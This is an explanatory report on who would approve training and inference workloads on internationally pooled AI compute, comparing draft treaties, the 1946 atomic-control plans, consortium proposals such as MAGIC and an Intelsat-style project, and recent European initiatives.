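# Who approves permitted workloads on internationally pooled AI compute

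## Background: pooled compute and what approving a workload means

Pooled compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that several states control or monitor together, whoever owns the machines. Proposals for pooling usually include an approval body, an institution that decides which workloads may run. A workload is a defined computation, such as training a new model or running a service that answers users' questions. No such body exists. If states created one, it might end up licensing all advanced AI without anyone having passed a licensing law, because advanced AI needs chips. It might also favour the states or firms with the most influence over it, unless rules on representation, appeal and publication prevented this.

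### What chips do, and why control over them matters

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Companies install them in data centres, buildings that supply the power and cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

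A model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. Developers start with pre-training on a large body of text or other data, then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or do a particular kind of work. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, including when it carries out tasks as an agent.

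Chips give governments a way to control AI development because they are physical objects made in very few factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading chips, three companies make most of the specialised memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most complex machines on the production line. Models are much harder to control. The parameters of the largest openly released ones take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and anyone who has them can copy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore advises governments to track chips from the factory onwards. It considers searching for secret data centres less promising, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites.

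Controlling AI through compute works far better for training than for inference. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. Containing a dangerous model that already exists would mean monitoring even small clusters, so Barnett wants governments to be able to stop such a model before anyone trains it. Compute controls also become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years.

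### Who has the compute now

Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the total goes out of date quickly.

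Most AI compute is in the United States. According to the newest count, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is about 18% when measured by number of chips, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

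Other published figures measure different things. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) was in China and about three quarters was in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of ownership at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity those companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute China has, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

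On any of these counts, most of the chips in a worldwide AI pool would be American, and the pool could not exist without the US government's consent. Scher and Thiergart see a practical advantage in this concentration, because a monitoring regime then needs fewer governments to take part.

Ownership by company is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone had about a quarter. But other companies often use these chips to train the leading models. The table combines the median estimates of use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with Epoch AI's reporting on ownership.

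| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI itself |

An approval body would face two complications. First, when OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's chips, someone has to decide which company applies for permission. Second, a body with authority over every chip would also have authority over work unrelated to the five developers, who together use about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the Stanford total. The rest goes to other work, such as choosing advertisements, adding AI features to search engines and serving ordinary cloud customers.

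### Monitored sites, shared machines and joint projects

"Pooling" covers three quite different arrangements, and people want them for different reasons.

Under the lightest arrangement, companies keep their chips but must house them in declared sites where inspectors or monitoring devices can track what the chips are doing. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a version meant to prevent catastrophe, in which states forbid training above a set amount of compute, move every sizeable cluster into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. Some training would continue, such as runs with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe fields, so the monitors would have to confirm that only approved workloads were running. Barnett thinks the chips would be fairly easy to find at present, since large data centres hold the vast majority of the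 world's AI computing power. But outsiders' knowledge of those sites is incomplete. Epoch AI's database of major data centres covered an estimated 46% of deployed capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%, so owners would have to declare much of the pool themselves.

A shared facility is a machine whose cost and computing time are split among several states, as European countries already do with supercomputers. The motive for sharing AI compute is access. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes sense for countries to split the cost of training, which is the same whether a model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. Each country can pay for its own inference, since that cost rises with the number of users. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5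 billion in 2025.

A multinational project goes further, because its members also pool researchers and data and build models together. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a project for mid-sized economies they call "bridge powers". They fear that a country relying on American or Chinese models risks data theft, degraded service or loss of access, while a country that avoids those models falls behind. Their partnership would compete with the leading developers without restricting them. Stronger versions would make one international project the only one legally allowed to build the most advanced systems, so that no single state could use them to dominate others.

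Approving a workload means different things under different arrangements. At a monitored private site, the approving body can forbid a job but has no machine time to allocate. The managers of a shared facility do allocate machine time, but they never have enough to meet demand. Inside a joint project, approval is mostly research management, and outsiders may have no way to apply.

### One applicant, three decisions

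Suppose a university group wants to train a model on bacterial genomes to help find antibiotics. It needs 512 H100s for 30 days. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the run would take about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is between the thresholds of 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that a 2025 draft agreement sets for supervised training. The chips would cost over $17 million at the H100's launch price, so the group has to use someone else's.

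Whether the job is safe enough to run depends on the computation and what could come of it. A rule based on compute alone would be easy to apply, and this run uses a modest amount. Judging what the model could do is harder, because even though its field is narrow, a model that is good with bacterial genomes might also help someone make a weapon. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international body might ideally approve a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm. They instead use the size of the pre-training run as a proxy, because they think AI safety is too poorly understood for more.

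Approval also means little unless someone can check that the job running on the chips is the one in the application. One method Scher and Thiergart describe is compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, a verifier re-runs parts of some of them on a machine both sides trust, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The university's job would account for 368,640 chip-hours. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods still needed years of development, but they thought physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

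Capacity is scarce, so someone must also decide who gets it, and a safe job can still be turned down. The group wants about 0.003% of the world's AI compute, but many others want compute too. CNAS (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute and warns that rising costs may price out researchers. It recommends that Congress give much more money to the National AI Research Resource, the American programme that provides researchers with computing time. Even with safety approval, the group would have to pay market rent at a monitored private site, or go through a committee, an auction or a queue at a shared facility.

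The remaining decision is whether the group may be a customer. It could be refused because its country does not belong to the arrangement, its government declines to sponsor it, or one of its doctoral students is a citizen of an excluded country. The same genome model could therefore be approved for one university and refused for another. American export controls, which have covered advanced AI chips for China since October 2022, already depend partly on the destination and the buyer.

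In practice these decisions get mixed together, for some good reasons. A reviewer worried about weapons has grounds to ask who will hold the finished model, which is partly a question about eligibility. But a refusal "on safety grounds" can then hide a shortage of chips or a diplomatic quarrel, and the applicant can't tell which. This matters because an applicant can redesign an unsafe job or wait for a free machine, but can do very little about its nationality.

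Today a group that one cloud company turns away can try another. Once the pool includes every sizeable cluster, a refusal on any of these grounds ends the project, so the body is in effect licensing AI.

How approval works would also depend on what counts as one job. Before its main run the group will do dozens of small trial runs, and afterwards it will want to post-train the model and let other laboratories use it. Large developers work the same way. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. A body that reviewed every computation separately would receive more applications than it could handle, but if it approved whole research programmes, it would have to trust applicants about much of the work within them.

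### Evidence in place of a track record

With no approval body to observe, the evidence has to come from substitutes, each with its own blind spot.

Draft treaties and proposals for joint projects set out the powers and procedures that their authors think necessary, but they don't show whether states would agree to them or how officials would use their discretion. Calculations from compute thresholds and chip counts can show how much AI work would need permission, but not how often reviewers would refuse it. Voting theory measures how often each member's vote could change a result under a given rule, but doesn't account for bargaining, friendship or threats. Economic theory and market records show how auctions, inherited shares and assignment by officials have worked for other scarce resources, none of which had quite the same mixture of commercial value and danger as AI compute.

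Experiments on expert panels measure how often reviewers agree about the same application, but most of those reviewers were judging merit, and reviewers might agree more or less often about danger. Records of public computing programmes show who receives machine time, although unsuccessful applicants to those programmes can still seek compute elsewhere. Histories of export licensing and denied access show that governments can use technical permissions for political ends. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because uneventful approvals are seldom written about.

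The records of international bodies show how state sponsorship and contests for leadership develop over decades, though the treaties governing those bodies were written for other subjects. Court and tribunal decisions show what an appeal can achieve once someone has standing to bring it, but they don't cover applicants who never had standing. Disclosure records let researchers compare behaviour before and after an institution begins to publish its decisions, but institutions usually change several rules at once.

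## Draft treaties: how a job would be approved

### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

The first plan for an international body of this kind came in 1946, when a panel working for the US State Department proposed an Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would carry out every "intrinsically dangerous" nuclear operation itself. Nations and their citizens could do everything else under licence, with little inspection. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the text.

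The panel counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a mine alone can't produce a bomb. A safe activity had to be physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. Medical tracers easily qualified. Power reactors qualified only if they ran on "denatured" fuel, altered to make it hard to use in a weapon, and even then a country might turn the fuel into a few bombs within two or three years. The panel decided against giving the authority a monopoly over everything because it thought people would resent the restrictions and the plan would lose support. In the chapter on this division, also on Atomic Archive, the panel warned that the line between safe and dangerous would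 keep changing and that the authority would have to keep re-examining it.

An equivalent of that physical test is hard to find for AI. The same chips can train a tumour detector one week and a forbidden model the next, so an approval body has to keep watching the operators. The panel hoped to avoid that for safe work.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), added penalties, including for running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms. This led to the dispute over the veto, because under the UN Charter any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block the punishment of any state, including itself. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but did not propose changing the veto on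 other subjects. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal to ban making and using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). All of those stocks were American. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and the UN never created the authority. But the veto may not have been why the plan failed. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

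### The 2025 draft agreement

The 1946 panel admitted that anything it wrote about policy was only a preface until someone drafted a charter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has now drafted one for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They call their numbers best guesses and leave many details to annexes that nobody has written. Readers can check the draft for contradictions and gaps, but they can't learn from it how inspectors would behave.

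Most of the approval rules depend on the size of the training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban, apart from carve-outs |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban |

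Sixteen H100s would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Scher and colleagues based their limit on unmonitored hardware on these times. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility. The ban would cover models that were already common in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the limit on training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict models by what they can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

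The separate post-training limit covers models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and developers had released many of them openly. The coalition couldn't stop people from using those models, but it could stop large modifications to them, so the draft treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. The limit applies to each run, but the articles contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. If a company proposed five post-training runs of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, the inspectors would have to decide whether this was ordinary development or evasion.

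Before a run in the middle band, the government of the country where it will take place must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff. The report must include all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The staff can examine the data under supervision and may refuse the run if they don't get enough access. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. The whitelist is partly meant to catch illegal research, since a new technique in the code suggests that someone has been doing some. Both inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this rule, which applies wherever in the world the run takes place.

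Carve-outs relax the rules for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. For such work, the Technical Body can allow a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under its oversight, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval.

The Technical Body can still intervene after approving a run. During training it can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. It can also have chips switched off if it can't verify what they are doing, with inspectors checking that they stay off. Barnett regards this as a last resort, since it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models. A milder option, and probably the closest AI equivalent of denatured fuel, is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training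 needs much faster connections than inference does, so a site with a slow network would still be useful for running models but poor for training them.

### Who decides

An Executive Council with two members, the United States and China, sits above the Technical Body. The Council can add members later, and it can invite other states to join its discussions without voting. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

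The Council has two members, and all its "proactive" decisions need consensus, so either member can block them. Each member can also veto any decision of the Technical Body. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. A Director-General who wants to stay in office therefore has to keep both governments reasonably content, or at least avoid displeasing both at once. The articles have no procedure for filling the post if the two members can't agree on a successor.

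The Director-General's one independent power is to immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either government can end it by doing nothing. No provision prevents the Director-General from making the same change again as soon as it lapses.

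Baruch wanted to punish violators through an institution that nobody could block, but Scher and colleagues give the two most powerful members a veto. Read literally, the veto covers pause orders, so the US government could cancel a pause on an American company's training run, and China could do the same for a Chinese company. Because the Council acts by consensus, either state could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely on other checks, which depend on each state being afraid of the other. The Technical Body must give both governments everything it learns, and both keep using their own intelligence services. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act alone, starting with sanctions and using sabotage or military strikes only as a last resort.

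### One medical model, step by step

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement and a group of hospitals there wants to train a model that finds tumours in scans. The run needs 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which puts it in the middle band. At the assumed speed, 64 H100s could finish it in about nine days. If the hospitals started from an existing open model, the run would count as post-training and would still be under the post-training limit.

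The table lists each point at which somebody has a choice.

| Decision | Who has discretion | Standard in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Send in the report | Brazilian government | A duty on the state; no route for the hospitals to apply themselves |
| Decide whether the work is restricted research | Technical Body's research division | Whether it materially advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
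| Grant a medical carve-out | Director-General; either Council member can veto | The Director-General considers the activity safe |
| Accept the access offered to patient data | Technical Body | "Sufficient access" |
| Ask for more documents | Technical Body | No limit |
| Allow small changes during training | Technical Body | None |
| Add a new technique to the whitelist | Technical Body; either Council member can veto | None in the training article |
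| Approve the run | US inspector and Chinese inspector, separately | Whitelisted techniques; no list of other grounds |
| Keep the chips switched on | Technical Body | "Sufficient assurance" about their use |
| Pause the run | Technical Body; either Council member can veto | "Worrisome" abilities or behaviour |
| Lower the thresholds during the run | Director-General for thirty days, then the Council | A security risk from waiting |
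| Test the finished model | Technical Body | None |

The two inspectors are the hospitals' biggest problem, because neither has to meet a deadline or give reasons, and only states can use the dispute procedure. If the American inspector refused to approve the job because an American company sold a competing product, the hospitals could not tell that refusal from one based on safety.

The medical carve-out may not help medical jobs get approved. It creates a presumption of approval "from the CTB", the Technical Body, but the two national inspectors issue the written approvals, and no article obliges them to follow the presumption. The presumption may well be meant to bind them, since it would otherwise do very little, and adding one sentence to the draft would fix this.

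Running the job without permission would expose the people behind it to the agreement's harshest measures, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Brazil couldn't easily leave the agreement either. Withdrawal takes 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable every monitored cluster and its advanced chip-making equipment.

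It is unclear whether an applicant from a country outside the agreement could get access at all. Article I reserves supervised AI activities for member states and denies non-members access. But according to the accompanying notes on chip production, non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet unless the coalition forbade it.

### How other designs divide the decision

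An earlier version of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. It has the same FLOP thresholds as the later draft, but its approval terms are better for applicants. Under Article IV, a single international agency reviews the run, which is approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, but a state can appeal against excessive delay. The agency also keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the later draft passes that information to the US and Chinese governments. Carve-outs need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, so one member's objection couldn't block them on a council of three or more.

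The later draft therefore gives two governments much more control. There is a security argument for this. Under automatic approval, a dangerous run could start because the agency was overworked, and neither the United States nor China is likely to trust an agency's word about what the other is training. But that argument doesn't explain why the draft also removed the right to appeal against delay.

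Both versions are less strict about hardware, giving chip sales between member states a presumption of approval. If Anyone Builds It explains in its notes that chips last only a few years, so the effect of a sale is fairly short-lived. A nine-day training run for a tumour detector gets no such presumption unless someone first grants it a carve-out.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would leave oversight of individual jobs to national regulators. Companies would first have to notify their government of the very largest training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually get approval in advance, as they already must for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. An International AI Agency would check whether each country's regulation was good enough. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without the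 agency's certificate could not import advanced chips.

Belfield's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which he expects to rise over time. He expects only a few companies to need permission, once or twice a year each. Training the Brazilian model would take 2,000 times less compute than the threshold, so no regulator would review it. The international body would still have great power over countries. If it withdrew Brazil's certificate, the hospitals could lose their supply of new chips even though no official had looked at their model.

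Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants fixed caps on the computation used to train and to run AI, written into law and built into the chips. Nobody could approve work above the caps. Below them, scrutiny would depend on the risk. Developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building or releasing them, while weaker or more specialised systems would get lighter oversight. The rules would apply nationally and eventually internationally.

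This would suit the hospitals, whose model does one thing. But Aguirre's most dangerous category is AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and a regulator would have to judge those qualities before the model existed. Scher and colleagues use FLOP because they think nobody can do this reliably. The judgement may be easier for a tumour detector than for a chatbot, since the training data gives a fair idea of how narrow a model will be. The bacterial genome model would be a harder case.

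### Would the agreement enable authoritarianism?

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they think the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Preventing this would give societies time to build better institutions. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

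The reply is strongest if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, the agreement concentrates power now to prevent a concentration that might come much later or not at all. Even if the reply is right about the danger, it supports only one part of the proposal, the ban on large training runs. It gives no reason to let an inspector refuse a hospital's model without explanation. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would do little to help anyone build superintelligence, though automatic approval after a deadline might.

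The paper suggests that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse. The articles provide some of these safeguards. Two rival governments with vetoes would find it hard to turn the system against each other, and every member state has a representative in the division that defines restricted research. Research on specific applications stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. But the vetoes don't protect a third country that both governments want to hold back, or an American or Chinese researcher whose own government abuses the system. Only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and it can ignore other members' suggestions.

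Transparency is the weakest of the three. Inspectors don't have to give reasons for refusing a training run, even to the applicant, although a state that attacks a data centre under the agreement must publish its reasons. The Technical Body may share summaries of its test results, but the details stay confidential unless the Director-General thinks releasing them may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. The draft protects whistleblowers unusually well, with anonymous reporting channels and offers of asylum for them and their families, but only if they report violations of the agreement or other serious risks of human extinction. An official who revealed that an inspector was refusing runs for commercial reasons might not qualify, because the draft doesn't forbid such refusals.

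## Consortium proposals: who would govern a shared AI project

The draft treaties keep the inspector separate from the developer. Other proposals have states develop advanced AI through a joint project, where approving a workload is an internal management decision. Most of these proposals also restrict what anyone else may train, so the project's members would be regulating their own competitors.

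### MAGIC, the only legal developer

The strictest early proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but roughly means AI that can do most human work. MAGIC would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid all other training runs above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Governments would make cloud companies block larger runs, and MAGIC would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

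The paper proposes that staff at one highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and look for designs they could prove safe. They would build more capable systems only after they succeeded. The first products would be scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and general-purpose systems would come later. All member states would share in the results once staff had checked them for safety.

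The paper gives much less detail on who would be in charge. Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead, but the paper specifies no vote shares and no procedure for deciding that a system is safe enough to build on. Membership wouldn't give a country's scientists access to the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues think openness conflicts with security, so they would have many states join the ban but limit the research to a few people. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips.

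Outside scientists could still do a fair amount. The university's bacterial genome model needs about half the suggested limit, so the university could train it without asking permission. Hausenloy and colleagues expect narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, to be unaffected, but that is true only of systems that fit under the limit. A footnote adds that MAGIC might run a "compute bank", a central pool that outsiders could use remotely while staff monitored their use. The bank would be an approval body in the ordinary sense, but the paper doesn't develop the idea.

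### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

A later plan takes its name and voting system from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes Intelsat's history.

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements founding Intelsat, which would own the satellites. The US government had kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country.

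Votes instead depended on each country's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members could together hold at most 17%, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European government. But if 60 days passed without agreement on a budget, a contract or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

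COMSAT, an American company, also ran the daily business of the organisation, in which the United States held most of the votes. The other countries accepted this because the agreements were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the US government promised to renegotiate. The new agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40%, however heavily the country used the satellites. Each country got one vote in a new assembly, while another body still weighted votes by use. By 1979, Intelsat had taken over management from COMSAT.

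The 1973 agreements also created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed. Intelsat faced competition from regional satellites by the 1980s and from fibre-optic cables by the 1990s. It became a private company in 2001.

With Intelsat, the United States agreed in advance to give up control of an important technology it dominated, and later did so. Its reasons may not apply to AI, since it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union and expected to lose its lead anyway. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make the same bargain if its dominance in AI were growing. We can also learn little from Intelsat about approving jobs, because it sold communication links, and telephone calls are all much alike.

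### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the model to AI. MacAskill describes the proposal as a work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. The nine founding members would be the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later.

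The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Later members, including companies, could buy another 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares and half by population. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none.

The United States could therefore settle most questions alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that builds it and deciding what principles it follows. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the requirement for founders' agreement. Without it, the eight smaller founders could influence these decisions only through their 15% of the votes.

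One or more existing AI companies would build the models under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States. To stop the US government from seizing the project, the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches at the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decryption would require six of the nine.

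Both safeguards need more detail. MacAskill doesn't say whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop any job in the project. If all nine had to agree, the United States could protect itself by refusing. Dividing the weights protects a model best while it is stored, because chips need the decrypted weights to run it.

Members would also need the project's approval to train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and would have to train it under oversight to check that it would not be able to automate much of AI research. The draft doesn't list these approvals as major decisions, so a simple majority would be enough. The United States alone could therefore approve an American company's run and refuse a Japanese one. It could probably also lower the threshold alone, since the draft lets the project set it. MacAskill may not have intended either result, and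 listing both as major decisions would prevent them.

Countries that did not join would still get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to agree not to carry out unapproved large runs or attack members, and would lose all AI-related trade if they did. But only members could buy chips as good as an H100. If the university were in a country outside the project, it could train its genome model without permission but might struggle to get the chips.

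### Approving the use of models as well

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), proposed in 2026, would control both training and inference. It would gather most of the world's leading-edge compute into a few remote sites and develop advanced AI there. Member states would use the finished models for approved purposes on machines the organisation tracked, and it would monitor all of the AI systems' interactions with the outside world. A hospital that only wanted to run an advanced model could therefore need approval, which it would not need under MacAskill's plan.

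The organisation would start with a powerful executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries jointly managed their coal and steel industries from the 1950s. National governments would keep some checks on the executive, and a parliament could dismiss it. Compute quotas would later take account of population and need, which would help poorer countries far more than quotas based on investment.

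The design gives members no fixed voting weights. It makes a project much easier to stop than to protect, since about 30% of the members (an illustrative figure) could switch off a site's compute. A low threshold makes it hard for a group of allies to shield a dangerous project, but it would also let 30 members out of 100 shut down a harmless one because they disliked its owner. If the switches failed, a state could attack the data centre with missiles. The sites would be remote partly to limit deaths from such an attack.

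### Partnerships that ban nothing

Abecassis and colleagues propose a "bridge powers" partnership with a few core facilities, in which members could contribute money, machines, data or researchers. One option is to give members licensing rights in proportion to their contributions, an idea borrowed from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The memo does not specify vote shares. It proposes government oversight combined with freedom for appointed managers, who would support many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs.

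The partnership's decisions would matter less than MAGIC's, because applicants it turned down could go elsewhere. The partnership also might not control its own supply of hardware. The memo assumes that members can keep buying advanced hardware, much of it from American companies, but the US government could use export controls to block those sales.

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a similar project with the European Commission, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French president's office in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as non-profit and puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Operations should begin in the second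 quarter of 2027, with initial funding of more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Advocates of a "CERN for AI" have asked for much more than that. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that one would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. Belfield cites a July 2024 news report that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had endorsed a €100 billion version.

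The Commission has since used CERN's name instead to promote its AI gigafactories, sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Its 2025 plan, quoted in AIwire (2025), presents CERN's ambition as their inspiration. A "virtual institute" called RAISE would spend €600 million on dedicated time at these sites for researchers, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The Commission also opened a competition that will fund a single project to train a frontier model, as it announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

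Holger Hoos, who also co-wrote the bridge-powers memo, and Morten Irgens think this falls short. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they call for one research centre with CERN's independence and stability, and warn against diluting the idea. The choice matters to applicants because a gigafactory can sell or allocate time to outsiders, while a single research centre would mostly run its own programme.

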